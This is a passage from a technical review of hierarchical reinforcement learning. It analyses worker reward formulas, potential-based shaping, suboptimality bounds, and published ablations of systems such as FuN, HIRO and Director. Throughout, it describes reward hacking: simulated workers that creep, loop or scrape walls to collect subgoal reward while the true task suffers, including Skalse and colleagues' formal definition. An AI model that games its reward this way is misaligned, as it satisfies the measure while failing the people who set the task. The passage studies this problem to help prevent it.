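Dietterich fixes this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. Exit's total is then −7 through the upper door and −9 through the lower, so its best policy is to use the upper door. But these pseudo-rewards are the value of the rest of the task, which the programmer usually doesn't know in advance. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves the whole hierarchy, updates the guesses and repeats. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly isn't always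 faster than learning without one. In practice, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to every successful ending and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to the others.

Dietterich deliberately chose the weaker standard for MAXQ. If the best policy for a subtask doesn't depend on what comes next, the agent can learn it once and reuse it anywhere. He proved that its learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy. With pseudo-rewards of 0, the robot would therefore still use the nearest door even after unlimited training.

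A small change to the maze makes the outcome much worse. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the second subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares, a door is now nearer than the goal. The robot leaves the left room, then the right room, and repeats this forever. It completes every subtask as defined but never reaches the goal.

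A manager that sets positions as subgoals could avoid the original problem by choosing the upper door as the subgoal. But the worker again goes to the nearest door if the subgoal covers both doors, for example because the goal space records only how far east the robot is.

Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best policy overall. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a fixed set of skills may exclude the optimal policy, which an agent choosing single actions can always express. In their example, a robot's ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

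### Progress rewards and the shaping theorem

Many of the exploits in the previous section depended on collecting reward repeatedly without getting anywhere. A progress reward, which pays only for the distance the worker has gained, prevents much of this. Li, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *HRL4IN*, used one for a simulated wheeled robot with an arm, which has to open a door to reach its destination. If $D_t$ is the distance to the subgoal at step $t$, the worker earns $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over an interval of $T$ steps the intermediate distances cancel, or telescope:

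$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T$$

A robot that starts 5 metres from its subgoal, moves to 3 metres away and returns to 5 earns 2 and then loses 2, so any loop earns a net reward of zero. At the wall in the earlier example, the nine-move detour now earns 1 and waiting earns 0, if the interval is long enough for the robot to arrive.

The cancellation is exact only without discounting, and Li and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 for the worker. A robot that steps 1 metre closer and then 1 metre back earns $1-0.99=0.01$. Repeating this forever would earn it about 0.5 in total, while walking straight to a subgoal 5 metres away at 1 metre per step would earn 4.9, so the robot has little incentive to loop.

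Changing the reward to $D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}$ removes even this small gain, because a loop then earns exactly as much as standing still. This is a case of potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an agent that already has a task reward $R$ and showed what a designer can safely add to it. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

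$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

$R'$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies. When $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the subgoal, the added term is the progress reward with the discount factor included.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof, again by cancellation. If $G$ is the discounted return under $R$ over $T$ steps, the return under $R'$ is

$$G'=G+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

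The starting state $s_0$ doesn't depend on the policy, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts every policy's return by the same amount. If the agent runs forever, the potential is bounded, and $\gamma$ is below 1, then the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any added reward that is not a difference in potential can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out. FuN's directional reward is not a difference in potential. Without discounting, such a difference adds up to zero around any closed loop, but the robot that crept uphill and slid back earned an average directional reward of 0.89 per step.

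The theorem's guarantee can fail when training stops after a fixed number of steps. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the last state can then have any potential, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can change which policy is best. One remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state.

For a worker under strict reward hiding, the theorem protects nothing useful, because the worker has no task reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates additive shaping, which supplements the task reward, from reward replacement. Paying a worker only for subgoals is replacement. With $R=0$, every policy is optimal for $R$, and the worker's return over a fixed interval is just

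$$G'=D_0-\gamma^T D_T$$

If the designer sets the final potential to zero, as the remedy requires, every behaviour earns $D_0$, so the worker has nothing to learn from. The leftover term is the only part of a progress reward that trains the worker to approach its subgoal, and the theorem holds only if that term is removed.

A designer could instead treat a goal-reached reward as the underlying reward and add the progress term to it. Under the theorem's conditions, the shaped reward would have the same best policy as the goal-reached reward. In the earlier example, that policy takes the 11-step route along the glass wall.

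*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping (2025)* reviews later methods that, under certain assumptions, convert many kinds of intrinsic reward into a form that preserves the optimal policies of an environment reward. A worker therefore still needs access to that environment reward to benefit.

Changing subgoals also weakens the protection against loops. Suppose a manager alternates between two subgoals 5 metres apart. Without discounting, the worker earns 5 for each trip, so after ten trips it has earned 50 and is back where it started. The distances cancel within each trip but not across trips, because each new subgoal changes the potential. The worker can't start this loop itself because it doesn't choose the subgoals, but its reward would be high throughout.

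### A bound on what the hierarchy can lose

The shaping theorem concerns a single policy's reward. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) asked how much task reward a two-level system loses because its manager can act only by setting subgoals.

In their analysis, the manager picks a subgoal $g$ every $c$ steps, and the worker's training turns the current state and the subgoal into a way of behaving for the next $c$ steps. They write this mapping as $\Psi(s,g)$. They then compare the best possible manager that has to work through $\Psi$ with an ideal one that can directly choose any $c$-step behaviour. The loss is the largest gap in value between the two, over all starting states:

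$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\Psi)=\sup_{s}\left(V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi^*_{\mathrm{hier}}}(s)\right)$$

Here $V$ is the expected discounted task reward, $\pi^*$ is the policy under the ideal manager, and $\pi^*_{\mathrm{hier}}$ is the policy under the manager limited to subgoals.

The bound depends on how closely subgoals can reproduce arbitrary behaviours. Take any state $s_t$ and any $c$-step behaviour $\pi$, and let $\varphi(s_t,\pi)$ be a subgoal meant to make the worker do something similar. For each step $k$ up to $c$, let $\epsilon_k$ be the total variation distance between the states that the two behaviours lead to after $k$ steps. This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose that, for every state and every behaviour,

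$$(1-\gamma)\left(\epsilon_1+\gamma\epsilon_2+\dots+\gamma^{c-2}\epsilon_{c-1}\right)+\gamma^{c-1}\epsilon_c\le\epsilon$$

where the left side is a weighted average of the $c$ distances. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\Psi)\le\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}\,\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute task reward in any state. In words, if some subgoal can closely reproduce the effects of every possible behaviour, the best manager loses little by working through subgoals.

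The weights add up to 1 for any interval. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=10$, the state at the end of the interval carries about 91 percent of the weight because it determines everything that follows. The nine earlier states share the rest, so damage that doesn't affect the final state counts only while it lasts.

The condition on $\epsilon$ is strict. Under any hierarchy, two policies that start in the same state can differ in value by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The bound falls below this trivial limit only when $\epsilon$ is less than $1-\gamma^c$. At a discount factor of 0.99, $\epsilon$ must be less than about 0.096 if the manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps, or 0.01 if it sets one at every step.

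If the goal space contains only positions, some behaviours may have no close match. For example, a robot might be able to carry a glass gently or crush it along exactly the same path. If no subgoal produces the gentle grip, the glass ends up broken instead of intact, so the final states don't overlap and $\epsilon$ is close to 1. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee, though the hierarchy may still lose little task reward, because the condition also covers behaviours that no task needs.

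The analysis also assumes that the task reward depends only on the state, so if scraping a wall lowers the task reward, the state has to record the scrape. The analysis compares the best possible managers under a fixed mapping $\Psi$, so it leaves out any loss from a manager that learns badly or a worker that is still changing.

Nachum and colleagues' main result shows how to learn a goal space that keeps the loss small, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary distance reward. At each step, their worker maximises the expected value of

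$$-D(f(s),g)+\log\rho(s)-\log P_\pi(s\mid s_t)$$

The first term is minus the distance between the subgoal $g$ and the state's features $f(s)$. The second favours states that are common under a reference distribution $\rho$, and the third favours a wider spread of outcomes. The usual distance reward has only the first term. The result also gives the last step of the interval more weight, which the usual reward does not.

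In all but the simplest simulated robot environments, an approximate version was the only learned goal space to perform nearly as well as hand-picked position coordinates. In one task, a four-legged robot had to push a small block through a corridor. The learned features responded more strongly to the block's position than to the robot's, although the robot's position still mattered early in each attempt. A manager using this goal space could set subgoals for moving the block, whereas the goal space in the football task left out the ball.

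### Whether the manager can compensate

In Dayan and Hinton's feudal scheme, the manager has to correct a worker that meets its subgoals in unhelpful ways. Nachum and colleagues' analysis makes this defence more precise by treating a subgoal as a label for the behaviour it triggers, whether or not the worker reaches the place it specifies. A manager trained on the task reward can therefore keep the robot off the wall by choosing whichever point has that effect as the subgoal, even if the robot needs to go somewhere else.

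The manager can best control the worker's route when it sets subgoals close together. Suppose a robot on an open grid has to go from (0, 0) to (3, 3), moving only to neighbouring squares, and its worker gets a goal-reached reward. All 20 shortest routes earn the worker the same reward. If the task requires the robot to go three squares right and then three up, the manager can set (3, 0) as the first subgoal and (3, 3) as the second, which leaves only one shortest route.

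If the task instead requires a staircase of alternating right and up moves, the manager has to set every square as a subgoal. If it skipped a corner, the worker could take either of two equally short routes. The manager therefore makes six decisions for six moves and loses the benefit of planning over longer stretches, which Nachum and colleagues call temporal abstraction.

In the limiting case, the manager sets a new subgoal at every step. Nachum and colleagues show that the loss is then zero if, in each state, every possible action has a subgoal that can produce it. But the manager is then choosing every action, so it has to make as many decisions as it would without a worker.

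A predictable worker needs fewer subgoals. If the worker on the grid always goes right before going up, the manager can get the first route by asking for (3, 3). If the worker picks among the 20 routes at random, the manager can count on that route only by adding the subgoal at (3, 0). A worker's habits also change during training. Li and colleagues found that once a single policy had solved the task, its training was more stable than HRL4IN's. They attributed the difference to HRL4IN's worker, which could carry out the same manager action differently as it learned.

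The manager also has to observe the conditions in which a habit causes harm. Suppose the worker's usual route doesn't reduce the task reward on a dry floor but reduces it by 10 on a wet one, a safe detour always reduces it by 2, and the floor is wet one day in ten. A manager that can't observe whether the floor is wet will choose the usual route every day, because its average loss is 1 and the detour's is 2. If the manager could observe the wet floor, it would choose the detour only on wet days, and the average loss would fall to 0.2.

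HRL4IN offers some evidence that the manager's reward matters. In its 3D environment, the task reward includes a small penalty for collisions. Only the manager is trained with this penalty, because the worker is rewarded for progress towards subgoals. The full system reached its destination in 96.3 percent of attempts, while a version without the collision penalty never did. This is consistent with the manager learning to steer the worker away from collisions. But removing the task reward's bonus for progress also cut success to zero, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the manager was compensating for the worker's habits.

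Good management didn't remove all the inefficiency. In a simpler grid environment, Li and colleagues' best model reached the destination every time but took 19.2 steps on average, compared with 14 for the shortest route. Imperfect learning at either level or the limits of the hierarchy could explain the difference.

No choice of subgoals helps when every available subgoal produces the same harm. Suppose the robot carrying the glass can accelerate faster with a tighter grip, and its worker gets a goal-reached reward based only on position. The tight grip gets the robot to distant subgoals sooner and does no worse on near ones, so the worker may use it every time. The manager can slow the robot down by setting subgoals only ten centimetres ahead, but it can't use them to request a gentler grip, so it could avoid breaking the glass only by never asking the robot to carry it.

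A designer can fix this by letting the manager control more than subgoals. HRL4IN's manager sets subgoals and also chooses which parts of the body the worker may use, so it can switch off the arm while the robot drives. When Li and colleagues removed this option, the robot still succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts, but its score on their energy-saving measure fell from 0.453 to 0. The manager's reward still included the energy penalty, but subgoals alone gave it no effective way to keep the arm still. Li and colleagues based their energy measure on which body parts were in use, not on measured power, so the size of the difference is only a rough guide.

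### When different rewards lead to bad results

The theorems so far compare optimal policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, considered any change from one policy to another. They call a pair of rewards hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If $J_1$ is the worker's return and $J_2$ is the task's, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ pleases the first measure and hurts the second. The earlier routes to the doorway are an example: the worker earned more by scraping along the glass, and a large enough task penalty for damage would reverse that order.

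Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms, though the true reward is lower. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot's only choice for each room is to clean it or not.

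This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 from the incomplete reward, which counts only the attic and bedroom, and 1 from the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 from the incomplete reward and 1.9 from the true one. The first robot therefore scores higher on the incomplete reward even though it does worse on the true one.

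Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Since policies can vary smoothly, some small change in policy will raise one return and lower the other unless one of those conditions holds.

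Even when a worker's policy is nearly optimal and reaches almost every subgoal, some change to it can still raise the worker's return and lower the task's, although the loss may be tiny. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem when its conditions hold because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable rewards can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on one line. If the task reward prefers one policy, any other reward that distinguishes the two must either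 agree, which makes it equivalent to the task reward, or disagree, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

Hackability means that hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it is far from guaranteed. Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low worker reward and a high task reward, even if training would never find them. It doesn't measure how much harm a change does.

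Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the same criticism: knowing that two rewards are hackable doesn't reveal whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental. They propose judging an agent against two reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it is detrimental. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, with the benefits of past and future human effort gone. For a degree $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

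$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

The definition is useful only when the baseline value is above the orthogonal value. All the values are expectations that account for the designer's uncertainty before deployment, so one bad run doesn't determine whether the definition is met. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves people worse off than if they had no robot but isn't a catastrophe.

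Suppose a depot would produce 100 units of value without a robot, 150 with an ideal robot, and 0 if everything people had built up there were lost. A robot that takes needlessly long routes might bring the total to 140. It is suboptimal, like the robot that leaves by the nearest door, but the depot is still better off with it. If the robot damages enough goods to bring the total to 95, it is detrimental, but its catastrophe degree is only 0.05. At a total of 20, the degree is 0.8. The same pair of hackable rewards could lead to any of these totals.

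## Experiments that change only the worker's reward

An ablation changes one component of a system and leaves the rest alone. To test a worker reward this way, researchers replace its formula, retrain the manager and worker together, and compare task performance. This shows whether the choice of formula matters in practice, which worked examples and theorems can't establish.

However, we can't tell from a lower task score what the worker did wrong. Suppose a robot docks in 90 percent of attempts under one worker reward and in 10 percent under another. The second worker may have found an easy way to collect its reward, such as creeping in the requested direction. Or it may have hardly learned to walk, because the reward gave it too little to learn from. Its reward would be high if it had found a shortcut and low if it had hardly learned to walk, but most ablations report only the task score.

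In *Select-to-Act* (2026), a manager guides the worker with instructions in natural language, and a learned model supplies the worker's reward. Removing that model cut the win rate sharply. *Select-to-Act* attributes the drop to the worker being unable to learn effectively from the sparse reward that remained. If that is right, the worker failed because it learned too slowly, not because it exploited its reward.

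### Directions or targets

In 2017, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a version of FuN whose manager set absolute targets in the latent space instead of directions. They changed the worker's reward to match and kept everything else the same. For each method, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and averaged the scores of the five best agents. On Atari games, the version with absolute targets learned to play but scored well below the original.

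This result was published as learning curves, without a table of scores. Keeping the best five agents out of 100 favours a reward that works very well with a few settings over one that works fairly well with most. The change in reward also affected the manager, since choosing a point in a latent space is a different problem from choosing a direction.

Another FuN ablation cut the horizon $c$ from ten steps to one. This removed the reward's protection against a worker that moves forward slowly and regularly moves back. Scores fell, but by less than in the other ablations. The horizon also appears in the manager's learning rule, so this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the worker's reward either.

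A year later, Nachum and colleagues got the opposite result with HIRO. They replaced its distance reward with FuN's cosine and trained the simulated four-legged robot on four tasks. In Ant Push, a movable block stands in the robot's way. Walking straight ahead pushes the block to where it blocks the route to the target, so the robot has to go around the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The table gives averages over ten random seeds, using the best policy from 10 million steps of training in each run.

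| Task | Measure | Distance reward | FuN's cosine |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ant Maze | Success rate | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.33 |
| Ant Push | Success rate | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.17 |
| Ant Fall | Success rate | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| Ant Gather | Apples minus bombs | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.85 ± 1.17 |

Nachum and colleagues label the ± figures as standard errors, but the maze's 0.33 can't be one, because the standard error of ten success rates between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.17. It is probably a standard deviation, which measures how much the individual runs differed. If so, an average of 0.16 means that at least one run succeeded in roughly three-quarters of its tests or more, while most runs almost always failed. The maze was still solvable with the cosine reward, though success was rare.

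One possible reason is that the worker had no incentive to move quickly. FuN's worker gets that incentive from the task return, but Nachum and colleagues don't describe adding a task reward to the cosine. Without one, a worker that moved slowly in the requested direction would still have earned full reward.

The robot's legs may also have got in the way. HIRO's subgoals cover its joints as well as its location, so leg movements count towards the direction of travel. Suppose the manager asks the robot to move 10 units forward without changing its joints. In one step the robot moves 0.1 units forward, and each of its eight joints turns by 0.1 radians. The cosine for that step is

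$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+8\times 0.1^2}}=\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.33$$

The robot is walking in exactly the right direction but earns only a third of the full directional reward. Under the distance reward, the same leg movements add about 0.004 to a penalty of 9.9. FuN reduces this loss by averaging the directional reward over ten steps, because the legs swing back while the body keeps moving forward. If each joint is always 0.1 radians from its position at each earlier step, the average reward is about 0.80. The worker could still raise its reward by moving its legs less, which might make walking harder to learn.

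Nachum and colleagues report neither the robot's speed nor the worker's own reward, so either explanation could be right. Their measure of success may also have made the cosine reward look worse. In the three navigation tasks, the robot succeeded only if it was within 5 units of the target on the last of 500 steps. A directional reward never rewards stopping, so the manager would have had to keep turning the robot around to keep it near the target.

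Nachum and colleagues also built the FuN variants themselves, because the official code wasn't available. They added FuN's components to HIRO one at a time, which is a cleaner ablation but a weaker test of FuN. FuN's cosine reward was designed to work with a particular rule for training the manager, and was used for games played from images. When they added three of FuN's main components together, the robot never succeeded at any of the navigation tasks.

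More recent comparisons with FuN change too many things at once to settle the question. In *HERAKLES*, a language model acts as the manager, and the worker gets a sparse reward for completing subgoals stated in words. It scored 39.1 in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, against 7.8 for a re-implementation of FuN, over five seeds. The score combines success rates on 17 goals, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The two systems also had different managers and goal spaces, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

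### Matching a state in a learned space

In 2022, Hafner and colleagues compared four worker rewards in Director, again reporting the results as learning curves. Three of the rewards used inner products: the max-cosine reward, the plain inner product, and the inner product divided by the square of the subgoal's length. All three performed well across the tasks, while negative Euclidean distance did substantially worse.

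The plain inner product works surprisingly well given that it rewards overshooting, which shows that a loophole in a reward formula doesn't always do much damage. Perhaps the learned features prevent large overshoots, or perhaps the manager learned to compensate for them.

They attribute the poor result with distance to features that don't matter for a given subgoal. An inner product ignores such a feature if the subgoal's value for it is zero, but with Euclidean distance the worker still has to match that zero.

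Suppose a state has only two features. The first is 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is closed, and the second records the colour of the wall. The manager's aim is an open door, whatever the wall's colour, so it sets the subgoal (1, 0).

| Worker's state | Negative distance | Inner product | Max-cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 0), open door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3), open door, other wall colour | −3 | 1 | 0.1 |
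| (0, 0), closed door | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3), closed door, other wall colour | −3.16 | 0 | 0 |

Under the distance reward, a worker at a closed door with the right wall colour earns more than one at an open door with the wrong colour. The inner-product reward depends only on whether the door is open. Under the max-cosine reward, a worker earns more at either open door than at either closed one, but the wrong wall colour still lowers the reward by 0.9, because the reward divides by the larger of the two lengths and the wall feature makes the worker's state vector longer.

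The explanation therefore fits the plain inner product better than it fits Director's own reward. Director's manager also can't set features to zero at will, because it only chooses a short code, which a decoder trained on states the agent has visited turns into 1,024 features. Hafner and colleagues suggest masks as future work, so that a manager could set targets only for the parts of the state that matter.

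*Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a much stricter worker reward, which counts a subgoal as reached only if every dimension of the state matches exactly. This leaves no tolerance for the worker to exploit, but it also makes the worker match details that the task may not need. The worker can achieve exact matches in training because its subgoals there are mostly nearby states from recorded trajectories. The manager's reward uses the environment's looser test of success.

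### Why HIRO and Director point in opposite directions

HIRO did better with a distance reward and Director did better with a cosine reward, but the cosines tested in the two papers measure different things. For HIRO, Nachum and colleagues tested FuN's formula, which compares the robot's movement with a requested direction. For Director, Hafner and colleagues used max-cosine, which compares the worker's current state with a requested state. The max-cosine reward is highest only at the requested state, so it still gives the worker a target, as HIRO's distance reward does.

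| System | Goal space | Better worker reward | Worse worker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuN (2017) | Learned from images | Direction of movement | Absolute target |
| HIRO (2018) | Raw positions | Distance to target | Direction of movement |
| Director (2022) | 1,024 learned features | Similarity to target | Distance to target |

The goal spaces also suit different reward formulas. In HIRO's raw positions, one unit of distance means the same thing throughout training, and the manager needs most of the quantities it can set. Director's features come from a neural network that keeps changing during training, so their scale can change, which alters every distance. Many of the features may also be irrelevant to the current subgoal.

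Director's reward would fit raw positions badly, because it depends on where the map's origin is. Suppose a robot is at (8, 0) and its subgoal is (16, 0). The distance is 8, and the max-cosine reward is

$$\frac{16\times 8}{16^2}=0.5$$

If the designer moves the origin so that both coordinates increase by 100, the robot is at (108, 100) and the subgoal is at (116, 100). The distance is still 8, so HIRO's distance reward doesn't change, but the max-cosine reward is now 0.96. A worker far from the origin would get nearly full max-cosine reward before it moved.

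A distance reward in a learned space worked badly in both the Director and HIRO papers. When Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a learned goal space in place of raw positions, the robot never succeeded in the maze, Ant Push or Ant Fall, and it scored only 0.03 in Ant Gather.

The two results may have different causes, though. Nachum and colleagues argue that raw positions give the worker a useful signal from the start, while a learned space has to become meaningful first. Director's features improve even without any task reward, because the network that produces them learns to reconstruct images. Its distance reward still did worse, so poor features early in training can't alone explain both results. The results also don't rule out distance rewards in every learned space. In their other 2018 paper, Nachum and colleagues got good results by training the features and the worker's reward to fit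 each other.

### Giving the worker the task reward

Adding the task reward to the worker's reward gives a rough measure of what the subgoals leave out. If following subgoals already made the worker do everything the task needed, adding the task reward should make little difference.

Vezhnevets and colleagues trained one version of FuN's worker on the directional reward alone. This version did better than the version with absolute targets and the versions that trained the manager in other ways, but worse than the full system, whose worker also received the task reward. They concluded that the worker benefits from receiving the task reward.

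They also varied the weight $\alpha$ on the directional reward from 0 to 1, with the learning rate fixed. After 200 million training steps, higher weights were associated with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best weight could be lower.

Director's worker normally gets no task reward. Hafner and colleagues tested a version that did, with a weight of 1 on the subgoal reward and 0.5 on the task reward. They compared both versions with DreamerV2, a non-hierarchical agent that also learns from a model of its environment. The tests covered 20 image-based control tasks and 55 Atari games.

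The worker without task reward learned a wide range of tasks but performed somewhat worse than DreamerV2. Adding the task reward closed the gap and raised Director's median Atari score above DreamerV2's. Hafner and colleagues concluded that the task reward mattered less to the worker than they had expected. They suggest that the task reward helps the worker fill in details that the manager may be unable to specify because it sets a subgoal only every eight steps.

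This probably understates what subgoals leave out in other systems. Director's subgoals can describe anything the model has learned about the image, and an Atari screen usually shows the score. In Pong, the manager set a subgoal with a higher score on the display, and the worker met it by outplaying its opponent, so meeting the subgoal was almost the same as doing the task. This isn't possible for a robot whose subgoals contain only positions.

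The improvement could also have a cause other than better execution of subgoals. A worker with the task reward can do well even if it ignores a poor manager, just as DreamerV2 does well without a manager. Hafner and colleagues similarly argue that if the workers in earlier hierarchies needed task reward, it is unclear whether the manager helped.

Extra reward for the worker can hurt performance. Director's manager gets a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. When Hafner and colleagues gave the worker this bonus too, performance in their maze for a four-legged robot got worse because the leg movements became too chaotic.

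### Distances that reflect reachability

Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it can underestimate how far a robot has to travel. Several recent systems therefore learn which states are easy to reach from one another. The 2025 paper *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* does this with a graph of up to 200 visited states. Each time the agent moves from one stored state to another, the connection between them gets stronger. A neural network then learns to predict the strength, from 0 to 1, of the connection between any two states, including states outside the graph.

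The method keeps the distance reward and adds this prediction to it:

$$r=-\lVert s'-g\rVert^2+\alpha_l\,C(s',g)$$

Here $s'$ is the position the worker reaches, $g$ is the subgoal and $C$ is the predicted strength of the connection between them. The weight $\alpha_l$ was 0.1 in the experiments. The manager's reward gets a similar term.

The paper tests the two additions separately in HIRO and three later systems, on tasks including two mazes, Ant Gather and Ant Push. Each curve averages 20 runs. Changing only the worker's reward had a limited effect. Changing only the manager's reward worked better, especially when the task reward was sparse, and changing both worked best.

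The worker's term is small, so its small effect makes sense. The robot in the earlier example stands 1 unit from its subgoal, with a wall in between, and can get there in nine moves. Over ten steps, the squared-distance part of the reward gives it −10 for waiting and −64 for taking the detour. If the network's predictions stay between 0 and 1, the new term can add at most 1 to the detour's total, so waiting still earns far more. The term can affect the worker's choice only when the two options have similar distance rewards.

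The connections in this graph are also the same in both directions. A robot can easily drop off a ledge that it can't climb back up, but a symmetric measure gives both trips the same value. *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026) notes the same limitation in methods that represent travel time as Euclidean distance in a learned space.

*From Connectivity to Rewards*, the 2026 successor to the graph paper, gives the connections a direction. It also links each state to several earlier states, with weaker links for longer gaps, so the network can learn about routes of more than one step. The worker's reward is again a distance plus a weighted connection term. The method generally improved all four systems it builds on, but it also changes the manager's reward, so the improvements can't be attributed to the worker's reward alone.

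A learned measure of reachability depends on where the agent has been. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) explain in *DHP* that an agent that stands still or moves in circles collects misleading evidence about how far apart two states are. Recordings of experts can also mislead, because they may contain no collisions with walls. If the robot at the wall has never gone through the gap, its graph will show no route to the subgoal, so the learned term will give it no incentive to set out when it most needs one.

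Sharma and colleagues use a simpler test to train their manager. They simulate the worker for a fixed number of steps and count the subgoal as reachable if the final state is similar enough to it. The manager gets a reward of 1 for each part of a plan that passes. In an environment with 25 rooms, their agent succeeded more often than earlier methods and took shorter routes.

The worker in this system still gets Director's max-cosine reward. The reachability test uses the same measure, so any error that barely lowers the worker's reward, such as the closed door in the earlier example, could also pass the test.

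Sharma and colleagues also found that rewarding reachability could create a new loophole. If the manager earned the sum of the rewards for all parts of a plan, it could choose the starting point as a subgoal and earn reward without making the problem any easier. This would split the job into a trivial part, which passes the test at once, and the whole original problem. To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues score each split by the worse of its two parts.

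*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines reachability with directions. It trains a latent space on recorded data so that distances reflect travel time, then rewards the worker for moving in a requested direction within that space:

$$r=\left(\psi(s')-\psi(s)\right)^{\top}h$$

where $\psi(s)$ and $\psi(s')$ are the latent positions before and after the step, and $h$ is a direction of length 1. Unlike FuN's cosine, this formula doesn't divide by the length of the movement, so creeping no longer earns full reward. In the earlier comparison, FuN's reward gave slightly more to a robot that advanced 1 unit than to one that advanced 300. If those positions were latent positions, this reward would give them 1 and 300.

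It also removes the reward for creeping uphill and sliding back. While the direction stays the same, the formula is a progress reward in a learned space, so a worker that ends where it started earns nothing in total if rewards aren't discounted. The reward can still mislead the worker wherever the recorded data gives the wrong travel times.

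## Experiments where the subgoal is reached and the task suffers

A low task score in an ablation may only mean that the worker failed to reach its subgoals. In other experiments, workers reach their subgoals but take an inefficient route, arrive at the wrong time, or leave their surroundings in a state that makes the next step impossible.

### Costly routes

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a single hallway cell. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, which ends the episode. Each step in a field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of -1. All other steps give 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

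The best path goes around the field and reaches the goal on the 18th step, so it is worth $0.99^{17}\approx 0.843$. Any path that enters the field is worth less than 0, and so less than never moving, because the agent loses at least 1 before it gains 1, and the later reward is discounted.

The hallway is a natural subgoal, since every path to the goal passes through it. A shortest-path subtask gives the agent −1 per step until it reaches the hallway, much like HAC's goal-reached reward. The optimal policy for this subtask goes straight through the field. A policy paired with a rule for when to stop is called an option.

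Sutton and colleagues gave their agent a planner instead of a learned manager. The planner repeatedly updated its estimate of each cell's value by using accurate models to predict the result of each action or option, including the reward lost in the field, and keeping the highest value. It always found the best policy eventually, but it took longer with the shortest-path option than with single actions alone.

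Sutton and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the option slowed planning. It adds a fifth look-ahead to the four for single actions, so each update takes more work. It may also have been slow because it was rarely part of a good route. An option that avoided the field needed the same extra look-ahead and still made planning much faster, so the extra work can't be the main problem when an option is useful.

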